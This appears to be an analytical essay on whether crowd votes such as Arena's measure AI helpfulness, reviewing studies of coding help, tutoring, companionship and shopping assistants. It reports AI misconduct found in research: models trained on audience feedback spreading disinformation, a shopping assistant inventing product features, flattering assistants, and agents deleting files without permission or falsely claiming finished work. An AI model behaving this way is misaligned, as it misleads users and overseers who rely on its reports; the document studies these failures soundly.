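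The paper became known for some alarming figures, such as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for a 6.3% increase in sales. These are relative increases in mostly rare behaviour, and some of the pairs are mismatched. The 6.3% comes from one training method and the 14% from the other. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The table gives the actual rates for the models that also learned from comments. "Wins" is the share of contests a trained model won against its untrained version.

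| Behaviour | Qwen wins | Qwen before and after | Llama wins | Llama before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
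| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, which is worrying, but most of the increases are small. The researchers tested the models on 1,024 products. If Llama wrote one sales pitch for each, about 23 were misleading before training and 27 after, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is too large to explain that way.

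Two results don't fit the idea that models win audiences by lying. Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's sales pitches barely won more often after training, yet slightly more of them were misleading. At least some of that increase may come from retraining a model on its own writing. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase the audience's choices caused.

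El and Zou also checked whether real people would react like the simulated audience. They showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same share as with the simulated audience. But nobody in the study bought anything, so it couldn't show whether the more persuasive description would have left buyers happier with their purchase.

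## Do the answers people choose leave them better off?

Crowd voters choose an answer before they send the email, run the code or sit the exam, so they don't yet know how well it will work. To find out whether people benefit from the answers they prefer, researchers have to record both what people liked and how they got on afterwards. Several studies have done this with programmers, school pupils, people in a quarrel and people who talk to an AI for company.

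The blogger Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, argues that judging isolated answers is different from using a model to get work done. He once asked two anonymous models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. Their long answers broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better. If he had been debugging a program, he could have tested their answers by running the code. He thinks people with a job to finish end up using the model that helps them finish fastest, regardless of which one they would vote for.

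His main evidence is that many people thought Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models were the best available for most of 2024, although the models did poorly on the leaderboard. A difference in tasks could also explain this. Jung and colleagues found that Claude models ranked far higher for data processing than overall, so programmers and Arena's voters may both have been right about their own requests.

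### Programmers

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared how much people liked AI coding help with how much it benefited them. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming problems as they could. Some worked without AI, while others had either a model that suggested code as they typed or a chatbot beside the editor. The models are far out of date, but the gap between what people liked and what helped them still matters.

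| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The larger CodeLlama model saved its users about a minute per task, while the smaller one saved no time. Yet people accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it lower. They complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code and that its chatbot took about ten seconds to reply, when the others took five.

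GPT-3.5 came first in every column of the table, so a company that picked the best-liked of the three models would also have picked the one that saved the most time. Approval and time saved disagree only in how they rank the two CodeLlama models, and the evidence for that disagreement is weak. Each combination of model and format had only about 25 to 35 users, and the difference in acceptance between the two models could easily be chance. The study is better evidence that approval is a rough guide to time saved than that it is misleading.

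Models that scored higher on coding tests also tended to save people more time. Caoui found that voters tend to favour models with high test scores, so this gives some indirect support for using votes. But the benefit levelled off. The GPT-3.5 chatbot scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama chatbot on a standard coding test, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. No model clearly increased the number of tasks people finished.

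Programmers can accept a suggestion with one key press, and they often do so just to see the code laid out, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still in the file after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from the larger CodeLlama model remained more often than code from the smaller one, which matches how much time each model saved programmers. Checking what programmers kept, even within a minute, measured helpfulness better than counting what they accepted.

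### Pupils

A pupil who has finished her practice problems gets no immediate signal of how much she has learned, unlike a programmer, who knows straight away that something is wrong when a program fails its tests.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a short exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly varied what each class could use during practice. Some classes had only their books and notes, others had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and the rest had a tutor built on the same model, which had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

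| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 | How pupils thought they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 | No worse than pupils without AI |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 | Better than pupils without AI |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The pupils who used it didn't notice that they had learned less. Pupils who used the tutor thought it had raised their exam scores, but it had made little difference.

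The drop in exam scores seems more likely to have come from pupils letting the chatbot do the work than from its wrong answers. When the researchers sent GPT-4 the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it got the problem right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered practice scores but had little clear connection with the drop in exam scores.

Pupils overestimated how much both kinds of AI helped them. But the tutor's users rated their learning higher than the ordinary chatbot's users did, and they had in fact learned more. A crowd vote only compares assistants with each other, so it might well have picked the tutor, but it couldn't have revealed that pupils with the ordinary chatbot would have learned more from their textbooks. The trial doesn't settle which assistant would have won, because each pupil used only one and nobody asked them to choose.

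Ordinary AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with standard AI tools. When they were then tested without help, those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain lasted at least a week. Their essays were hardly better while they had the AI, but a week later, writing without it, they wrote in a better style and kept closer to the point. These delayed gains were larger for students who had asked the AI to explain concepts.

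These students were older than the Turkish pupils and new to the topic, while the pupils were practising something a teacher had just explained. Either difference could explain the opposite results. How people use the assistant seems to matter a lot, and a vote on an answer doesn't record it. Someone may vote for an explanation because it helped them understand, or because it ended with a solution they could copy.

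In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Rojas (2025) reports a classroom experiment with 57 students in two sections, one of which used AI. Students in the AI section gave higher ratings for how well they had grasped the concepts and how much time they had saved. Their exam scores were also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether their good impression was right.

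### People in a quarrel

A pupil who learns less is mostly the one who loses out, but an assistant's bad advice about a quarrel can also harm the other person involved.

Cheng and colleagues, who found that people prefer an assistant that takes their side, also measured how the advice affected them. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of chat.

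People who got the flattering replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the assistant again for similar questions. On seven-point scales, they were about one point surer that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger among people who read a single flattering reply, who were 1.5 to 2 points surer and 1 to 1.5 points less willing. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

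The gap between what people approved of and how they fared was clearer here than in the programming study. People didn't seem to knowingly choose comfort over honesty, since they described the flattering assistant as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way.

However, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". An assistant that always blames the user isn't honest either, and few people would want one. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. So the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much comes from criticism making them contrite.

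For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The researchers also recorded what participants intended right after the chat, but didn't check whether they made up with the other person. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and the wish to use the assistant again, which is weaker than being unable to do without it.

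### Four weeks of company

One chat can't show whether people keep liking an assistant or whether it does them any good over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

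The researchers made five versions of one Llama model, from cold and formal to very friendly. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding more of it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show more interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model more distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

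In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only four points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen a little and ratings of the cold ones had risen. An early vote would therefore have correctly favored the friendly versions, but it would have made the preference look nearly three times as large as the one that lasted.

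By contrast, users of the friendly versions became more attached. They were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the friendly versions had no detectable effect on their emotional health (with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations), loneliness or social ties.

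That is good evidence that friendliness did neither much good nor much harm, at least over four weeks and little more than three hours of conversation. People were in a slightly better mood, by 2.5 points, right after talking to the friendly versions. Defenders can fairly count that as a benefit, just as an enjoyable film can be worth watching without improving anyone's mental health. But this effect shrank with time too.

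Ratings of helpfulness did match the outcome. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how helpful the AI had been, they rated the friendly and cold versions about equally throughout the month. Participants could apparently tell that they enjoyed the friendly versions more but got no more use out of them, whereas an Arena vote combines the two judgements.

People liked a moderately friendly version best, and the friendliest one put them off. The moderate version also left them most attached. On the researchers' scale, where an unaltered Llama is 0 and the friendliest version is 1, liking and attachment both peaked at 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. A developer who tuned such a model for votes would probably make people more attached to it without making them any better off.

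### Is continued use better evidence than a vote?

Defenders can accept these results and reply that a single vote isn't the best sign of what people want. Someone who has used an assistant for months has seen how its answers turned out, and she keeps spending time or money on it. If she switches to a rival, she has probably found something better. On this view, companies should track which assistants people keep using.

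Continued use is good evidence when people can see the results and leave easily. A programmer whose tests keep failing will notice and can try another model the same afternoon. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, the code that stayed in people's files was a small example of such evidence, and it was a better guide than their first choice.

But people also stay with a model for reasons that have little to do with quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a chat app where people can switch between models and occasionally choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. People used GPT-4.1 far more than any other model, but the blind votes ranked GPT-5 Chat first and GPT-4.1 tied for third. Habit could explain the difference, or GPT-4.1 may have been on the app for longer. Continued use of a model doesn't show that people prefer it if they never tried the alternatives.

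A developer can also raise retention by making people need or miss the product. The Turkish pupils who relied on the ordinary chatbot learned less, so they would have needed it more for the next set of problems. A company that judged its products by return visits would have rated that chatbot above the hint-giving tutor if the tutor had taught them well enough to manage alone.

Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose wish to continue no longer matched their enjoyment, by comparing how each person's ratings of the AI and sadness when conversations ended changed over the month. Attachment and enjoyment moved together for most people, rising for 45% and falling for 18%. But 23% grew more attached while liking the AI less. This pattern was more common with the friendly versions, by about one extra person in every 23, and by one extra person in every 11 among those who also talked about personal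 matters.

Those 23% are not addicts, and sadness at the end of a chat is only a rough sign of wanting more. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI. Still, a company would see these users as loyal customers. The effect also took time to appear. People who talked to a friendly version only once were no keener on AI companionship a month later, so a test based on single conversations would have missed it.

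Retention is a better measure of helpfulness than votes mainly for tasks like coding, where users can see whether each answer worked. People who use an assistant for learning, advice about other people or companionship may keep using it for a year without finding out how it has affected them.

### Asking people later

If people judge badly because they judge too soon, the obvious remedy is to ask them later, or when they have more at stake. Researchers have tried this in three different ways.

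Scale AI moved the vote into people's own conversations. While someone is chatting with a model she chose, the app sometimes offers to compare its answer with a rival's, with the models' names hidden. She can decline before seeing the answers. If she votes, the conversation continues from the answer she preferred. This should reduce trick questions and idle clicks, because most people are there to chat and their choice affects the rest of the conversation. About 60% of users had voted three times or fewer.

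Users still favoured long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. On difficult prompts, Claude models that reasoned at length before answering beat the same models without the extra reasoning, so users did seem to recognise better work there. The extra reasoning made little difference on the easier prompts, which made up most of the traffic.

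Answers that took longer to load also tended to win. Scale AI suggests people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though some unmeasured difference between the models could also be responsible. The programmers who used the slow CodeLlama chatbot complained about waiting. A slow answer barely inconveniences a voter who is watching two at once, but it delays a programmer with every question. Moving the vote into a real conversation doesn't remove this difference, because people still vote before they have used the answer.

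On Arena's coding site, people ask two anonymous models to build a website and can try out the results before voting for the one they prefer. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 of these votes, keeping only those where the user spent one to ten minutes with the websites. Several of the researchers work for Arena.

They then had AI judges guess which site had won. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time with only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot of the opening page as well, and 69.1% with a record of another AI clicking through the site. So the votes seem to depend a little on how the sites worked. But clicking through a site also reveals more of its design, so part of the last gain could come from looks. A second AI judge did no better with the extra material. To find out whether the extra minute improved people's votes, researchers would need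 to compare them with quick votes on the same sites.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some voters may still prefer a broken site. People notice more when they keep working on something. The researchers went through 67 conversations in which users built games with an AI, and turned the users' complaints into a list of things that should have worked, such as a character being able to stand on a platform. After human checks, the list had 323 items. Unlike a vote, a complaint like this gives the developer something specific to fix, though it covers only the faults that users run into.

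The same team also trained a website-building model using a reward model that judged sites from recordings of them in use. Compared with training on a reward model that read only the code, this cut the share of sites that failed to build by 7.2 percentage points and made the code 36% shorter, with similar overall quality. A predicted preference is more useful when it is based on something close to what the user will experience.

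The third approach is to wait for people's judgments until they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping assistant. They trained two versions of a small Llama 3 model, with another AI model playing both the customer and the judge. For one version, the judge compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, it first learned whether the purchase had met the customer's needs.

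Then 200 people each shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. They could learn about the products only by asking one of the two assistants. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Finally, everyone rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
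|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit score is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. More expensive suitable products score less than 1. Shoppers did worse with the first assistant than if they had all bought nothing, but at first they rated it as highly as the second assistant. The first assistant had learned to say that products had features they lacked.

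If these ratings followed bell curves, we can convert them into rough vote shares. Before the outcome, a random user of the first assistant would have given it a higher rating than a random user of the second gave theirs about 51% of the time. After the outcome, the second assistant would have received the higher rating about 71% of the time. On Arena's scale, that is a change from a near tie to a lead of about 155 points for the second assistant.

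Waiting works because it leaves the assistant less to gain by lying. When a customer rates the service on the spot, she is partly rating the television she expects to receive, and the assistant can raise her expectations by inventing a feature. Once she knows what she has bought, the invented feature no longer raises her rating. Real outcomes can take weeks to arrive, so Liang and colleagues used an AI model to simulate them during training. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the reason to deceive, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant trained this way also made fewer things up on general tests unrelated to shopping.

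The experiment made deception unusually easy, because shoppers couldn't read a label or look at another website, and unusually harmful, because a single missing feature made a product worthless to them. It shows that two equally popular assistants can differ greatly in how much they help people, but not how often this happens with the assistants people use today.

Outcomes are also much easier to simulate accurately for a television than for most of what people ask about. A screen either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but it is far harder to predict whether an apology will mend a friendship or what a pupil will remember in June. A simulator can also repeat the user's mistake. If it treats garlic kept in oil at room temperature as safe, as the cook does, it will predict a pleasant dinner, and training will reward the assistant for agreeing with her.

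## Which findings would settle the dispute?

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment changed their minds about an assistant once they knew what they had bought. That would worry many defenders of crowd votes, but it can't refute someone who defines helpfulness as whatever people choose on the spot. Such a person can agree that the shoppers regretted their purchases and still say the assistant helped them, because they liked its answers at the time.

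Critics can make their own view just as hard to refute. If people turn out to learn more from answers with headings, a critic who dislikes headings can still say they should have wanted plain prose. No experiment can disprove that claim, because it is a standard rather than a prediction.

### What evidence can't decide

Experiments can show whether votes predict informed choices and later benefit, and whether they still do after a developer has trained on them. Experiments can't show which of these an assistant ought to serve, or how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In the earlier example of shortened software instructions, a study could measure the minutes each user gained or lost, but somebody would still have to decide whether the total matters more than how many users gained and how many lost.

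Evidence can still make a definition hard to defend. Suppose nearly everyone who learned that an answer was false said it hadn't helped them. A defender who insisted that it had would be overruling those users, and would lose her best argument against the critics, which is that nobody should overrule users' judgement.

Both sides should write down what would change their minds before anyone collects data. Defenders might agree to give up their view if people fared worse with a model trained on votes than with the model the developer started from. Critics might agree to give up theirs if a model trained heavily on votes made no more errors than before and its users fared as well as users of other models. Both sides should also agree on the measures in advance, since a researcher who compares 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level can expect about one to differ by chance.

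### Change the presentation, keep the content

In the simplest experiment, editors write a few hundred ordinary answers in two styles, such as a plain paragraph and a list with headings, and other people check that both versions make the same claims. One group of participants votes for the version they prefer. Each person in a second group reads one version of each answer, chosen at random, while researchers time them and test what they understood. The groups have to be separate because anyone who votes has read the content twice.

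Defenders of crowd preference would expect the version that wins votes to help people understand more or finish sooner, while critics would expect it to do neither. The result could easily differ by feature. For example, tables might help people compare phone contracts, while a cheerful opening might not help at all.

Researchers would need to measure how much voters overrate lists, not just whether they do, because the harm depends on the amount. They could delete steps from the formatted version of a recipe, tell voters what is missing, and see when the plain version starts to win. Suppose the vote is tied when one step is missing, so voters value the formatting as much as that step. The researchers could then have people cook from the recipes. If losing the step ruins 20 more dishes in every 100 and the formatting saves only five, voters value the formatting at four times its actual benefit,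 compared with a limit of about two times in the earlier model.

The main confound is the rewriting, which can change more than the editors intended. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment without testing comprehension, and people mostly disliked the artificially lengthened answers, although longer answers tend to win real votes. Changing a few words can matter too. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment where people chose between versions of an abstract with more or fewer of the words that chatbots overuse, probably because of training on human feedback. In most pairs, people chose the version with more of these words 54.5% of the time, but when the pair included "nuanced", they did so only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because readers had come to associate that word with chatbots. Using several editors and several rewrites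 of each answer would reduce the problem.

Zilinskas and colleagues have called for the voting part. An arena could run it with little effort by showing some visitors a restyled copy of an answer.

### Vote, check the facts, vote again

Researchers could also measure informed choice directly. People would vote on answers to their own prompts, then vote again on the same two answers the next day. For the second vote, a third would get a couple of minutes and no help, a third would get as long as they like, and a third would get unlimited time plus a report on which claims are true. The first group is necessary because people sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. Even the trained researchers on SciArena repeated only 94% of their choices.

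The direction of the switches matters more than their number. Suppose model A beats model B by 640 votes to 360. If 100 of A's voters switch to B and 100 of B's switch to A, a fifth of the votes have changed but the totals stay the same. If 150 leave A and only 50 leave B, a fifth have again changed, but A wins by 540 to 460 and its lead on Arena's scale falls from 100 points to 28.

Defenders would predict few switches on writing and conversation, and switches elsewhere that mostly cancel out. Critics would predict many switches on medicine, law and data analysis, mostly away from answers that sounded confident or agreed with the user. *Computer Agent Arena*, a study of AI agents that operate a computer, gives defenders some reason for optimism about tasks where people can watch the work being done. It found across 2,201 votes that correctness was the main influence on people's preferences,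 though it is harder for people to see whether a drug dose is correct.

The fact-check is the main confound. Marking a claim as false suggests to voters that they should care about it, and some will switch answers because they think the researchers want them to. Including trivial errors would help detect this. If voters abandon an answer over a wrong publication date as readily as over a wrong dose, they are probably reacting to the marks without considering how serious each error is.

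Arena already does the part of this experiment that takes the most work. For its factuality ranking, Arena randomly sampled about 130,000 text contests and 40,000 contests between models that can search the web. Its software extracts claims that can be checked online, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins on factuality. About 87% of the claims in the text contests were true.

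The models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their scores from votes, but that doesn't show how many people would have changed their votes after seeing how the answers scored. Arena's factuality scoring never penalises an answer for making no checkable claims, so a model can score well by saying very little, and users would have good reason to vote against it. To find out what informed users prefer, Arena would have to show voters the factuality results and ask them again.

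### Train copies of one model harder and harder

Neither of these experiments involves training, so they can't show what happens when votes become a target. To find out, researchers need to start with a model that has learned to imitate good answers but hasn't yet been trained on preferences. They would then train several copies on the same votes, letting each drift further from the original than the last. They would put another copy through the longest training with the winners and losers shuffled at random, to show how much of any change comes from the training process rather than the votes.

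All the copies then answer new prompts. Some have known answers, some come from users with a false belief, and some set a task that a program can check. New voters also compare the copies' answers, because a fall in accuracy could come from a reward model that predicts votes badly or from the voters themselves:

| Reward model's score | New votes | Accuracy and honesty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
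| Rises | Rise | Rise or stay level | Votes are still a safe target |
| Rises | Fall | Fall | The reward model has flaws that people notice |
| Rises | Rise | Fall | People prefer the worse answers |

Defenders would predict the pattern in the top row even under heavy training, while critics would predict that pattern at first and the one in the bottom row later. The middle row would be an engineering problem that a developer could reduce by collecting more votes.

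Gao and colleagues used a large model in place of the public, so their falling scores belong in the middle row. Wen and colleagues' result is close to the bottom row, since people approved of wrong answers more often after the models were trained on Arena votes, but those models were small and old.

The choice of starting model is the main confound, since weak models have more to gain from bluffing and blunt ones may benefit more from votes. The experiment would need at least one strong model, with both a blunt and an agreeable starting version. AI graders could also distort the result. According to Arena, AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, so a judge related to the trained model might miss its decline. Where possible, it is safer to grade answers against a key and programs by whether they work.

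The leaderboard's history is a rough substitute. Arena reports that vote-based scores have climbed at nearly every company, while only OpenAI's flagship models have steadily become more factual. Google's and Anthropic's stayed about as factual over the year to July 2026. Vote-based scores can evidently rise without much gain in factual accuracy. But accuracy mostly didn't fall either, and the companies changed many other things at once, so these trends can't show what training on votes did.

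### Give people one assistant for several weeks

The last experiment would measure later benefit. Researchers would train two assistants from the same model, with equal effort, one on votes and the other on what happened afterwards, such as whether code still worked a week later or whether a student could solve the next problem alone. They would then randomly assign people to one of the assistants for, say, eight weeks, without telling them which. A third group would get the original model.

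Defenders would expect the people with the vote-trained assistant to do at least as well as the others and to enjoy it more. Critics would expect them to like it just as much in the first week but to be worse off by the eighth, particularly in learning and in disputes with other people.

The outcome-trained assistant has an unfair advantage if researchers judge both assistants by the outcomes it was trained on. Goodhart's law applies to outcomes too. An assistant trained to get students to solve the next problem might drill them on that kind of problem and teach them little else. The trial should include outcomes that neither assistant was trained on, preferably chosen by people who didn't build either one.

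Some people will stop using their assistant, and the researchers have to include them in the results. Otherwise the comparison would cover only the satisfied users who stayed. Including them is also fair to defenders of crowd preference, because an assistant that people can't stand won't help them, however good its advice is.

Several studies have done part of this. Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, but each shopper made only one purchase. Kirk and colleagues followed people for four weeks, but they varied how friendly the assistant was rather than whether its developers trained it on votes or outcomes. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta's users to versions trained for different amounts of approval, but they didn't measure the effects on users' lives.

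### How many votes are enough?

Suppose the researchers who restyle answers want to know whether voters prefer lists to paragraphs. If voters don't care, lists will win about 50% of the time. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of 55%, which is called 80% power. They also accept a 5% risk of announcing a preference when none exists. The number of votes they need is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

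The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 780 votes, the researchers would announce a preference for lists if lists won at least 53.5% of them. If the true figure is 55%, that would happen about four times in five.

Each of the 780 votes must pick a winner. Jung and colleagues found that 73% of Arena's votes do, so at that rate researchers would have to collect about 1,070. A smaller preference requires many more votes that pick a winner, about 3,140 for a preference of 52.5%. Researchers who want a separate result for each type of task need the full number for each type.

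The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, and votes from the same person aren't. If someone who loves lists votes ten times, she adds nearly ten wins for lists, but the researchers have learned about only one person's taste. When each person casts *m* votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of *r*,

votes needed = 780 × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each person casts ten votes and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1, the researchers need about 1,480 votes. If the correlation is 0.4, they need about 3,590. If each person votes the same way every time, they need 7,800 votes, because they still need 780 people.

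The experiment on overused words shows how much it can matter that the same people and texts appear repeatedly. People picked the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,038 choices. If the choices were independent, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points, and the result would be very unlikely to be chance. But *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* also reports a calculation that allows for the repetition. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, roughly what 1,000 independent choices would give. That puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split, which could well be chance.

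### What Arena records beyond votes

Arena has also started measuring what happens while people work with an assistant. In its Agent Mode, a model can search the web, run commands and create files to complete a whole job. The site picks a model at random for each session and compares the results. Users gave Agent Mode 160,480 tasks in one week before the ranking opened in June 2026.

When the ranking opened, Arena used five measures:

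- whether the user's final click on a task was approval or disapproval
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the model successfully fixed what the user corrected
- how many attempts it took to recover from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

These measures are closer to later benefit than a vote between two texts, because people have usually seen some finished work. Still, the first three depend on what the user notices during the session. Someone who doesn't spot a wrong formula in a spreadsheet will click approve. Arena also found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

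Arena soon had to correct two of the measures. The score for handling corrections counted only what a model did after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. On September 30, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. The score for failed commands had the same weakness, since a model that never failed got no credit. In October, Arena replaced it with a count of failures per command.

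The choice of measure can change which model looks best. On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models using more than a million sessions. The index combines task completion with praise and complaints, the handling of corrections and reliability with commands. These were its top three models:

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
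| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

Fable leads the index by 107 points but is eight points behind Sonnet on task completion, so its lead must come from the other measures. Someone who only wants the job finished might reasonably choose Sonnet and save about $25 a task, while someone who hates correcting an assistant might find Fable worth the money. More data won't settle which of them has the right idea of helpfulness.

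Other new measures cover misconduct that a voter would struggle to see. In October, Arena published an Alignment Index comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions. It counts unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of finished work. Newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

On December 3, Arena added a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena gave every model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each request was run five times per model in an environment cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.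 Votes are a particularly poor guide here because the victim of a scam doesn't vote, while the person who asks for help with it will prefer the assistant that provides it.

All of these measures stop when the session ends. But Arena already assigns models at random, so it could ask people a week later whether the code still runs or the report contained mistakes. That would be a shorter version of the several-week trial, at least for people who return to the site.

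### The most decisive test

The trial lasting several weeks would be the most decisive of the four because it alone measures how people fare after a developer has optimised for votes. Its vote-trained assistant would need to be one of the most heavily trained from the training experiment. If people with that assistant did just as well as the other participants, critics would have to drop the claim that optimising for votes makes assistants worse, at least for the tasks and the amount of training in the trial. If they did worse but liked it just as much, defenders could keep their position only by defining helpfulness as what people choose immediately.

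The other experiments would be less decisive because each side could more easily dispute what the results mean. Voters might overrate answers with lists or miss errors, but training on their votes might still do little harm. A trained model might become less accurate on tests, but its users might catch the extra mistakes before acting on them.

Asking people to vote again after a fact-check is the best place to start, because it is cheap and lets users judge by their own standards. With 780 people in each of the three groups, the study would usually detect a difference of five or six percentage points in the share of people who switch their vote. At $15 a person, it would cost about $35,000. Arena offers academics at American universities up to $50,000 per project, and its list of topics includes "measurement and validity". One of the first seven researchers Arena funded, Lihua Lei of Stanford,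 is studying whether the Bradley-Terry model is enough when people's preferences differ.

The long trial would cost much more. It would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a median person to the 54th percentile. Paying them $15 a week for eight weeks would cost around $377,000, not including training the assistants. That is too much for one of Arena's grants, but a small fraction of the company's latest funding round.
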